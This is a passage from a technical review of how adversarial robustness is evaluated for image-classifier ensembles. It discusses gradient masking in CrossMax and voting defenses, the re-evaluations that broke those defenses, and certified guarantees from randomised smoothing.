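The mean of the raw scores is (3.33, 8.33, 0.33), so averaging picks class 2 because the third predictor gives it a score of 20. CrossMax picks class 1, which two of the three predictors prefer.

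But the rule also removes most of the gradient. The winning class's score stays at exactly 0 under small changes to the image, because step 1 always gives a predictor's top class 0. The runner-up's −1 is the second predictor's score for class 2 minus its score for class 1, so an attack that tries to close the gap between the two leading classes gets its entire gradient from the second predictor. The cross-entropy loss adds a weaker term through class 3, which depends on the first two predictors, but neither attack gets any gradient from the third.

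In this case the gradient is useful to an attacker. Predictor 3 already scores class 2 highest, so predictor 2 decides the outcome. The rule makes the gradient less useful when all the predictors are right.

### CrossMax on the three-member ensemble

No CrossMax output can exceed 0, and any class that more than half of the predictors rank first gets a median of exactly 0. With two classes and an odd number of predictors, CrossMax therefore makes the same decisions as a majority vote, apart from exact ties. On the three-member linear ensemble, the nearest wrong answer is still at (1.6, 0.8), 1.789 from the input.

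The gradient is different. At (0, 0) the members' scores for the true class are 1, 3 and 2, and their scores for the other class are 0. CrossMax turns these into 0 for the true class and −1 for the other. The lead of 1 is the middle score minus the lowest score:

s₃ − s₁ = (2 − x₁ − x₂/2) − (1 − x₁) = 1 − x₂/2

The coordinate x₁ has cancelled out, although most of the shortest route to a wrong answer runs along it. A gradient attack that takes small steps therefore moves straight up the x₂ axis. At (0, 2) all three members have a score of 1 and the lead is zero, but all three are still right. Any step further up makes the lead positive again, so the attack stays at this tie, at a distance of 2.0, with no wrong answer beside it.

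With a budget of 2, a random start makes the attack succeed about one time in five, when it lands where member 1 is already wrong. There the lead equals the median score, which the attack can follow. Following the gradient of the mean score, the surrogate from the earlier example, works without a lucky start. It flips the vote at 1.818, and so it flips CrossMax there too.

Taking the third-highest value also means that if three layers rank cat first and three others rank dog first, both classes score exactly 0. Small changes to the image then leave both scores unchanged, so an attack gets no information about the two classes that matter most.

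### The claims

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these results, all without adversarial training:

| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with noisy copies only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| The same, with CrossMax over its layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three of these models, combined by CrossMax | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

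The best adversarially trained models on RobustBench at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. A small amount of adversarial training raised the new defense's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

The samples were small. The 71.88% comes from 128 images and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the comparison with the CIFAR-10 leaderboard means little.

The results also include a second, lower set of figures for the same models, with the best scoring 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100 after both attacks in the test. The two sets probably differ because the model draws new noise every time. AutoAttack counts an image as broken once the model gets it wrong, but the model may label the same image correctly when the evaluator feeds it back. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the accuracy on images fed back in this way.

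Their choice is somewhat defensible, since a noisy model makes some mistakes without any attack. But an attacker who can send an image repeatedly may need only one wrong answer. By the stricter count, the CIFAR-100 model scored about five points below the leaderboard's best instead of five points above it.

### The gap in AutoAttack's version for randomised models

Because their model is random, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack in the mode meant for such models and called it the hardest test available. This mode is harder in one respect, because it averages the gradient over repeated draws of the noise, as Expectation over Transformation does. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), it uses 20 draws. But it includes only two of the suite's attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, which both follow the gradient. It omits Square Attack,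 the only attack in the suite that could succeed when the gradient is misleading.

A randomised defense can therefore pass this test for the reason that is most important to rule out. Averaging over noise would not help an attack in the three-member example, because there CrossMax makes the gradient point in the wrong direction even without randomness.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan did run all four standard attacks during development, but without the setting for randomised models. They found that the first two, both gradient attacks, caused most of the loss in accuracy. This is weak evidence about gradient masking, because Square Attack compares scores from single queries and noise disturbs those comparisons. Their results tables cover only the two gradient attacks.

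Adding averaging to the full suite doesn't solve the problem either. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* tried the standard four attacks, with ten draws each, on defenses that apply random changes to the image. The four attacks did much worse than an ordinary gradient attack with averaging.

### Two arguments against masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered the possibility of masked gradients and tested for it by removing parts of CrossMax. They used a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training and attacked each variant separately:

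| Subtractions before combining | Second-highest value | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Step 1 only | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| Step 2 only | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Step 1, then step 2 (CrossMax) | 57.81% | 39.06% |

When they replaced the ranked value with a mean, accuracy fell only from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that the change should have destroyed the robustness if choosing a ranked value had merely hidden the gradient.

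A fall of nearly 19 points is compatible with masking by CrossMax, and the rest could come from masking by the noise, which every variant kept. The experiment also has a large margin of error. Step 1 subtracts the same number from all of a predictor's scores, so when the scores are averaged, it cannot change which class wins or by how much. "None" and "step 1 only" are therefore the same classifier in the right-hand column, yet their measured accuracies differ by almost eight points. A better test would have been to run the CrossMax version on adversarial examples computed against the mean version.

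In their other argument, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose attacks make sense to people will also be robust. Adversarial changes made to fool an ordinary network usually look like noise, but large changes made to fool the new defense looked like the target class. An attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge through it, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, an essay about the same work, Fort presented adversarial examples as a small, measurable case of machines failing to learn what people mean.

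Their own experiments weaken the link between recognisable attacks and robustness. When they built a change as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and small shifts during the search, attacks on seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers with no special defense also produced recognisable pictures. This method can make an attack look meaningful whether or not the model is robust. The pear and the cloud also came from changes of up to 128/255, so we can learn little from them about what happens within 8/255.

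### Testing the attack with planted adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to test whether an attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness. They modify the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack can find it. For each test image, the procedure is:

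1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget around the image, and one or more points on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points and one for the edge points. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
4. Run the evaluation's original attack on the new model.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at success on 95% of images.

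The test needs calibration, because planting many examples makes it too easy and hiding them in tiny regions can make it harder than attacking the real model. They therefore sample random points, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random sampling finds the planted examples almost as often as the attack does, passing the test is not evidence that the attack works. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and an attack that never reaches that rate fails the test.

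They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven of those evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because a bug let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and running 75 steps instead of 20 raised that share to 100%, and the corrected attack reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

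The evaluation of Verma and Swami's error-correcting codes was among the eleven failures. The evaluation of EMPIR, the vote among networks of different precision, passed although it was flawed. Its attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it could correct the model's mistake on an image that was already misclassified. The planted test can't detect this flaw, because the modified model labels every starting image correctly. In the other flawed evaluation that passed, random sampling alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

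An attack can also be useful despite a low score. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses scored below 95%, which suggests even stronger attacks exist.

### The re-evaluation

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on the new defense. The attack found only 60% of the planted examples, which makes it too unreliable to support a claim of robustness. We can't calculate a corrected accuracy from the 60%, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found it too irregular for the gradient to guide an attack reliably.

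They then attacked the defense in stages. The first stage reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 61.8% to 54.0%. Next they made a copy of the defense that averaged its predictions instead of applying CrossMax, computed adversarial examples on the copy, and tried them on the real defense. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Two further stages reduced it to 27.5% and then 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, the complete attack reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

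Like the surrogate for the three-member ensemble, the copy averages its predictors, so every predictor contributes to the copy's gradient, even those CrossMax would discard for that input.

Replacing CrossMax in the copy accounts for 21.4 of the 50.5 points lost on CIFAR-10, more than any other stage. Each stage's share depends on the order of the stages, but this one isolates the effect of CrossMax better than the ablation did, because the images that defeated the defense came from a model with a different aggregation rule. An attack on the real defense could have found the same images, but the one that used the defense's own gradient missed them.

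KellerJordan's public code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* makes a similar comparison with an ensemble of ten models. An attack transferred from the ordinary ensemble reduced the CrossMax version's robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%. If those models received no noisy copies, CrossMax alone produced the difference. In a similar setting, with ten separately fine-tuned networks and a budget of 4/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 22% accuracy for CrossMax and 4% for the plain median. They measured this large advantage only under gradient attacks on each ensemble itself.

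The contribution of the noise is harder to measure. The network with noisy copies but no CrossMax had kept 41.44% on CIFAR-10, so the noise and the multiple resolutions either added robustness or hid some adversarial examples. The full defense, which uses the same inputs and adds CrossMax, ended at 11.3% under the complete attack. Most of the 41.44% was therefore probably masking too, but confirming that would require running the complete attack on the simpler network.

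Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did not use a query attack for this result. They had the weights, which make a smooth copy very easy to build. The false tie at (0, 2) would not have affected a query attack in the same way, because the three-member ensemble has the same decision boundary under CrossMax as under a vote. On the real defense, a query attack would have had to average over many noisy answers, and one with few queries could easily have failed. A weak result from Square Attack would then have looked like confirmation of the gradient attacks, even though noise had disrupted Square Attack and CrossMax had disrupted the gradient attacks.

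### An error in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to the way the attack repeated itself.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept the image within 8/255 of that round's starting point. But each round started from the previous round's altered image, so the total permitted change grew by 8/255 every round. When Fort reproduced the attack, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any image grey, so the near-zero accuracy is not evidence of how robust the defense is.

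On 10 December 2024, Fort reported the problem to the first author, who agreed the same day. Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later. The figures of 11.3% and 13.8% come from the corrected version. One line of code measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have exposed the error before publication.

Fort's own attack, with the limit properly enforced, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. He concludes that the defense keeps a meaningful amount of robustness. His result is compatible with the 13.8% from the first re-evaluation, because that attacked a simpler model from a demonstration notebook, while he attacked a stronger one that used all 54 layers. Both numbers are upper bounds, and both are far below the 48% claimed for the defense and the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained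 model at the time. An undefended network would keep close to nothing, so the defense may well have moved the decision boundary a little.

### Images that also fool people

Fort raises a different objection to counting every success within 8/255 as a failure of the model. Some of the altered images that fooled his defense also fooled people, and a model that sees what people see has arguably made no mistake. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two of these images with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people took the altered image of a house for a road and the altered image of the sea for a mountain, as the model had.

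Two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. Ambiguity would also lower every other model's score, since a classifier that kept the original label would disagree with people. Yet the best adversarially trained model kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the same budget. Unless that figure is badly inflated, ambiguous images can explain only a small part of the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

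## Majority votes of adversarially trained networks

EMPIR and CrossMax combined networks or layers that had little robustness of their own, whereas Devvrit and colleagues took a majority vote of three CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust, each adversarially trained by a different method. Against their strongest attack, the ensemble had a robust accuracy of 57.32%, compared with 54.86% for its best member alone.

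One network used standard adversarial training and another used TRADES. The third used MART, a variant of TRADES that treats training images differently depending on whether the network classifies them correctly. The perturbation budget was 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255.

| Network | AutoAttack | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.94% | 48.72% |
| TRADES | 54.08% | 53.97% |
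| MART | 54.86% | 54.13% |

FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, did slightly better than AutoAttack on two of the networks. This was possible because Devvrit and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack without FAB. The best member therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 54.13%, and the vote appears to improve on it by about three points.

Adding the three networks' raw scores gave only 51.9%, because the least robust network's scores dominated the sum. Adding the scores of three networks trained by the same method gave 56.4% for TRADES and 55.7% for MART.

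### Four ways to attack the vote

A hard vote has no gradient to follow, so Devvrit and colleagues tried four substitutes, each of which works with existing attacks such as PGD:

- *Summed scores.* Add the members' raw scores and attack the resulting model.
- *Weakest member.* At each step, attack the member that is least confident in the true class among those that are still right.
- *Summed objectives.* Compute a margin loss for each member and attack the total. With Carlini and Wagner's loss, a member stops counting once it is wrong.
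- *Every majority.* Apply the previous method to each group of members large enough to decide the vote. Three members have three such pairs, but nine members have 126 groups of five.

The three-member linear example shows how the attacks differ. The table gives the distance at which each attack flips the vote, first with the original members and then with member 1's response to x₁ reversed.

| Attack | Original members | Member 1 reversed |
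|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible change | 1.789 | 3.041 |
| Summed scores | 1.818 | 4.0 |
| Weakest member | 1.844 | 3.162 |
| Summed objectives | 1.869 | 4.0 |
| Every majority | 1.803 | 3.162 |

All four attacks work well on the original members. With member 1 reversed, the x₁ terms of members 1 and 3 cancel in the sum, so both summed attacks move straight up the x₂ axis and go 32% further than necessary. The attacks that target the weakest member or one pair at a time go only 4% further than necessary.

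*Strength in Numbers* (2018) compared several losses for attacking an adversarially trained ensemble. The mean of the members' losses worked slightly better than the loss of a randomly chosen member, and much better than the largest loss. The largest loss belongs to the member that the attack has already fooled most thoroughly, so increasing it further does little to fool the others.

### A poor surrogate

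Devvrit and colleagues ran their stronger attacks on three voting ensembles:

| Attack | Three TRADES networks | Two TRADES, one standard | TRADES, MART and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on summed scores | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
| Summed objectives, most damaging pair | 58.28% | 58.83% | 60.59% |
| FAB on the weakest member | 56.62% | 57.54% | 59.03% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | 54.9% | 56.03% | 57.32% |
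| RayS, using labels only | 62.6% | 61.6% | 62.57% |

For the most diverse trio, attacking the summed scores gave a robust accuracy 7.9 points higher than attacking the weakest member did, so it overstated robustness by at least that much. An evaluator who had attacked only the summed scores would have concluded that voting improved on the best member by more than ten points.

The attack on the summed scores mostly fooled the standard network, and the other two outvoted it. FAB did even worse with this surrogate, leaving the vote's accuracy at 77.05%. FAB searches for a point just across the boundary of the model it attacks, and an image that barely fools the sum rarely fools two members.

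The surrogate probably failed because the networks' scores were unequal. Differences in the direction of their weaknesses explain the results less well. The changes that fooled two standard networks were almost as different from each other (average cosine 0.24) as those that fooled a standard network and a TRADES network (0.20). Yet PGD on the summed scores cut the accuracy of three standard networks to 55.1%, less than one point above their accuracy under the best attack. Replacing one of three TRADES networks with a standard one raised accuracy under the same PGD attack from 57.18% to 62.82%, while accuracy under the best attack in that set of tests rose only from 57.14% to 58.2%.

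### What RayS could show

Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS on about 2,500 images to show that gradient masking was not involved. The vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the test is useful for checking whether attacks using their substitutes had missed nearby adversarial examples. RayS needs no substitute because it queries the vote directly.

RayS left the most diverse trio with 62.57%, about five points more than AutoAttack on the weakest member, so it gave no evidence that the better attack had missed anything. But RayS used only labels and still beat AutoAttack on the summed scores by almost three points. With 2,500 images, the standard error is about one point, so that difference would have been a reasonable warning that the summed scores were a poor surrogate.

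The same check would have missed the problem for three TRADES networks, because attacking the summed scores overstated their robustness by four points but RayS did even worse. A query attack exposes a faulty evaluation if it beats the gradient attack, but if it doesn't, it may just be too weak to find what the gradient attack missed. The three ensembles also looked almost equally robust under RayS, although the best gradient attack ranked them clearly.

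Devvrit and colleagues don't report how many queries RayS made per image, or how well it did against individual members. Chen and Gu allowed RayS up to 40,000 queries, and its result against a single TRADES network was within about two points of the best gradient attack they ran. Testing RayS on one of the members would have shown whether the larger gaps here came from the vote or from using fewer queries.

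A model that resists query attacks may also still be vulnerable to adversarial examples made on another model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) found that ballot classifiers that were highly robust to black-box attacks on a single model still misclassified adversarial examples made on other models.

### How much of the 57% is real

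The best argument for the vote's robustness comes from its members. If no change within the budget can fool two of the three networks on their own, no change can fool the vote. Under AutoAttack, the members' robust accuracies add up to 156%, so an image has on average 1.56 robust members. Even if the robust images overlapped as little as possible, at least two members would be robust on 28% of them:

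1.56 ≤ 3q + 1 · (1 − q), so q ≥ 0.28

Here q is the share of images on which two or three members are robust. The members' figures are upper bounds, but adversarial training and TRADES have held up well under many attacks. The vote's accuracy under attack is therefore very unlikely to fall almost to zero, as EMPIR's did. The true figure is probably well above 28%, since images that are easy for one network tend to be easy for others.

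The 57.32% is still only an upper bound, and a stricter count by Devvrit and colleagues could have lowered it. They reported each attack separately, but an attacker could try all of them on each image and keep any success. For the attack on pairs of members, they reported the most damaging pair over the whole test set, although the best pair may vary from image to image. They left FAB and Square Attack out of AutoAttack after the two found only one additional adversarial example in a trial on 1,000 images.

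Running more attacks on single networks has lowered their measured robust accuracy only slightly. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered the robust accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses by less than one point compared with AutoAttack. The measured accuracy of a majority vote could drop further, because it also depends on the substitute gradient used in the attack.

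In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu softened each member's hard vote by dividing its scores by 0.1 and converting them to probabilities. They weighted the members' gradients by how strongly each member's margin affected the ensemble's output. With two classes, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the softened probability of the true class, and drops to zero once the member is wrong. A member with a margin of 0.1 has p = 0.73 and one with a margin of 1 has p = 0.99995, so the first gets over 4,000 times as much weight. The attack therefore concentrates on the weakest member that is still right, much as Devvrit and colleagues' attack does.

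They tried this on networks trained with DVERGE, which trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others. These versions also used adversarial training, and the budget was 0.03:

| Ensemble | First test | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, summed scores | 44.83% | 42.70% | 42.63% |
| Three networks, vote | 59.13% | 39.97% | 38.24% |
| Five networks, vote | 47.72% | 37.29% | 36.01% |
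| Eight networks, vote | 38.93% | 35.54% | 34.03% |

The majority vote of three networks had at first appeared 14 points more robust than the sum, but it turned out to be four points less robust. AutoAttack accounted for most of this change once it could follow the gradient of a softened vote, and MORA accounted for less than two further points.

Yu and colleagues did not test Devvrit and colleagues' trio. A twenty-point fall seems unlikely for that trio, because using AutoAttack on its weakest member already resembles Yu and colleagues' method. But their result casts doubt on smaller differences between voting and summing. When Devvrit and colleagues combined networks of nearly equal robustness, the best vote scored 59.17% and the best sum they tested scored 57.9%. AutoAttack could use the sum's true gradient but needed a substitute for the vote's, so the 1.3-point difference may come from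 the attack.

### More members and newer ensembles

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for using more networks in the vote. If the members fail independently on an attacked image, the chance of a wrong majority vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, if each member fails 30% of the time, a vote of three fails 21.6% of the time and a vote of nine 9.9%. Similar bounds hold if the members' errors are weakly correlated.

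An attacker who targets the whole ensemble looks for a change that makes the members fail together. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DVERGE voting ensembles became less robust as they grew from three members to eight. In Devvrit and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three TRADES networks had 54.9% robust accuracy, less than a point above the 53.97% for a single network.

Choosing members that fail differently helped more. Devvrit and colleagues ranked all 35 trios from a pool of seven networks. To avoid a full attack on every trio, they made adversarial examples against single networks and ranked the trios by how many of these the majority classified correctly. The most robust trio was always in the top three, though the full ranking matched the measured accuracies only moderately well. That trio's accuracy was 59.84% under AutoAttack on the weakest member, compared with 57.6% for its strongest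 member alone.

More recent methods train the members together. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, observed that images on which the members disagree lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary, and gave those images more weight in adversarial training. This fits majority voting, in which one member can change the outcome only where the others are evenly split.

*CEAR* (2026) combines two voting rules with proofs of robustness. Its empirical tests used APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and FAB, which all follow gradients, but not Square Attack. The proofs don't depend on those tests, but any measured robustness beyond what the proofs guarantee does.

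### REGroup and queries to the wrong model

Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, also used query attacks as evidence against gradient masking. Their defense needs no adversarial training. It takes an ordinary ImageNet network and lets its last five layers rank the classes:

1. In each layer, add up the positive activations of every feature map, and do the same separately for the negative ones. Rescale each set of totals to sum to one.
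2. Compare both sets with stored profiles of each class, built from 50 training images per class.
3. Rank all 1,000 classes by similarity, which gives two rankings per layer and ten in total.
4. Give each class one point for every class ranked below it, add the points from all ten rankings, and choose the class with the highest total.

The last step is a Borda count, a voting method used in elections. With two classes it is the same as a majority vote, but with many classes it lacks a majority vote's protection against one badly fooled member. Suppose nine rankings put cat first and dog second, while the tenth puts dog first and cat eleventh. Cat gains nine points over dog in the first nine rankings but loses ten points to dog in the tenth, so dog wins.

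Ranks stay constant until two classes swap places, so the gradient of REGroup's output is zero almost everywhere. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledged the need to rule out gradient masking. They ran SPSA, the Boundary Attack and an attack that shifts and rotates the image, and concluded that REGroup does not mask its gradients.

But the attacks had targeted the underlying network. Tiwari and colleagues kept only the altered images that fooled its ordinary output, then fed those images to REGroup. That is a transfer test. The table gives REGroup's accuracy for two underlying networks, on images that they had originally classified correctly:

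| Attack on the underlying network | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 76% |
| SPSA | 71% | 58% |
| Boundary Attack | 50% | 50% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 48% | 46% |
| PGD, at least 90% confidence in a wrong class, no fixed budget | 21% | 19% |

SPSA did less damage than PGD, but both attacked the underlying network, not REGroup. The result therefore suggests only that the network's gradient is reliable, which nobody had reason to doubt, and not that REGroup's is. In the last row, images pushed further past the network's decision boundary fooled REGroup much more often, even though the attack still ignored the rankings.

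The query attacks were also short. SPSA ran for at most 300 steps, with a batch size of 64. It fooled the undefended VGG-19 on 5,789 images, apparently out of 10,000, while PGD fooled it on 9,887. The Boundary Attack ran for 500 iterations and tried at most 25 directions in each, or 12,500 in total. Brendel and colleagues had needed about 1.2 million queries per image for their attack to converge on an ImageNet network.

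An attacker with the weights could test REGroup much better, because every step before the ranking is differentiable. The attacker could lower the true class's similarity to its stored profiles in all five layers at once and check each altered image on REGroup. A similar attack on a smooth copy of the defense succeeded in the re-evaluation of CrossMax, which also relied on inner layers. An attacker without the weights could run RayS or HopSkipJump on REGroup's final label. Tiwari and colleagues report neither test, so their figures do not show how close REGroup's own adversarial examples are to the original images.

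*ATHENA*, which combines many networks trained on differently altered images, sent its queries to the defended ensemble itself. For a fixed number of queries, the average distance between the original and adversarial images was 0.35 to 15.45 times larger than for an undefended network. The attack therefore made slower progress, but a longer search might have found closer examples. The test with access to the weights attacked a majority-vote version with the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. Even so, the ensemble's error rate was at best 10 to 20% lower than the undefended network's.

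## Randomised smoothing: a majority vote with proved robustness

The robust accuracies of the voting ensembles above are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower any of them. Randomised smoothing is a majority vote that comes with a lower bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, ran them through one network and returned the most frequent label. For each image, they could then calculate a distance within which no change alters the answer of an ideal version of the vote. Two earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same kind of vote.

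### The ideal vote and the computed vote

Let f be the network, which outputs only a label. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f outputs class c when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of x. The ideal vote returns the class with the highest p_c(x). Each p_c has a gradient everywhere, by the smoothing identity that NES relies on, even though f is piecewise constant. The ideal vote's label changes only where the two highest probabilities are equal.

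Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so in practice the program counts votes over a finite number of noisy copies of the image. If it used the same noise patterns for every image, it would be an ordinary hard vote with no useful gradient, and each member would be the same network applied to a differently shifted input. The proof applies to the ideal vote, which uses the exact probabilities, and a statistical test links the sampled vote to it.

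Smoothing the three-member linear vote with σ = 0.5 gives an attacker a useful gradient. At (0, 0), the vote mislabels about 1.7 in 10,000 noisy copies, and nearly all of these lie beyond member 3's boundary. An attacker who follows the gradient to lower the true class's probability therefore moves almost directly towards (1.6, 0.8), the nearest point that the hard vote gets wrong. The certified radius, within which the smoothed vote's label provably cannot change, is 1.789, the same as the distance to that point.

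### Why the radius holds

Let pA be the probability of the leading class and pB that of the runner-up. The ideal vote gives the same answer everywhere within a straight-line distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.653 = 1.163.

The proof for two classes imagines the worst network that fits the known facts:

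1. The attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The defender knows only that f gives the true class to a share pA of the original cloud. The other 1% of the cloud, in this case, could lie anywhere.
3. The damage is greatest if that 1% consists of the points that become most common after the shift, relative to how common they were before. For Gaussian noise, this ratio grows steadily in the direction of δ and does not depend on position in any other direction.
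4. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from the image.
5. After the shift, the true class still gets a share of at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

In the example, the true class keeps at least 91% of the noisy copies after a shift of 0.5, at least 63% after a shift of 1.0, and could fall to 50% at 1.163. A network with a flat boundary would fail just beyond that point, so Cohen and colleagues could also prove that pA and pB alone never guarantee a larger radius.

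Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that also explains the formula for several classes. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p_c) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. The leading class's value can fall, and the runner-up's rise, by at most that rate, so the two cannot meet until the image has moved by σ/2 times the initial gap between them.

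Neither proof assumes anything about f or the attacker. The guarantee covers gradient attacks, query attacks and attacks not yet invented, so it cannot be an artefact of a misleading gradient.

### Sampling and abstention

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how many get that label, and calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to one minus this bound, which can only make the radius smaller. The procedure abstains if the bound is not above one half. The second sample has to be fresh because the label may have been the most frequent in the first sample partly by luck, so reusing that sample could overestimate how frequent it is.

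If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.145, slightly below the ideal 1.163. If 990 of 1,000 agree, it is only about 0.99. Even unanimous copies can certify only a limited distance:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

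Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies. The prediction procedure abstains unless the leading label beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. On unaltered photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

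An attacker can sometimes force an abstention inside the certified radius. With two classes and 100 copies, the classifier abstains unless the leading label gets at least 67 votes. For the worst network in the example, the true class's share falls below two thirds at a distance of about 0.95, well short of the certified radius of 1.163, so an attacker who wants only a refusal can often get one there. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the true class keeps a clear lead.

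### Certified accuracy and measured accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least r. Apart from rare false certificates, it is a lower bound on the ideal vote's true robust accuracy at that radius. An attack gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy.

Salman and colleagues kept the certification procedure but trained the network on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. Some of their CIFAR-10 models also used extra training images. The table gives the best certified accuracy from each paper at each straight-line distance.

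| Images | Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.75 | 10% | 25% |

These distances are small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a full-size ImageNet photograph, moves each pixel value by about a third of one 8-bit step. With more noise, the method can certify larger distances, but accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' model with σ = 0.25 classified 77% of unaltered images correctly and certified none at a radius of 1.0. Their model with σ = 1.0 classified 47% correctly and certified 22% at that radius.

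The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes of length up to 1.74, so the last row implies a guaranteed accuracy of about 25% at that budget. The best adversarially trained model in the CrossMax comparison kept 73.71% under AutoAttack. We can't rank the models by these figures, because the smoothed model's true accuracy under attack may be well above 25% and the other model's may be below 73.71%. The conversion is also stricter than necessary, because a radius of 1.74 covers changes that the budget forbids, such as turning three pixel values from 0 to 1. At 2/255, where the required radius is 0.435, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2%, with 86.2% accuracy on unaltered images.

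According to *LipNeXt* (2026), later versions of smoothing first remove the noise with a diffusion model. The paper presents a rival method whose guarantees involve no sampling. Its objections to smoothing are that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image and that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high where security is critical.

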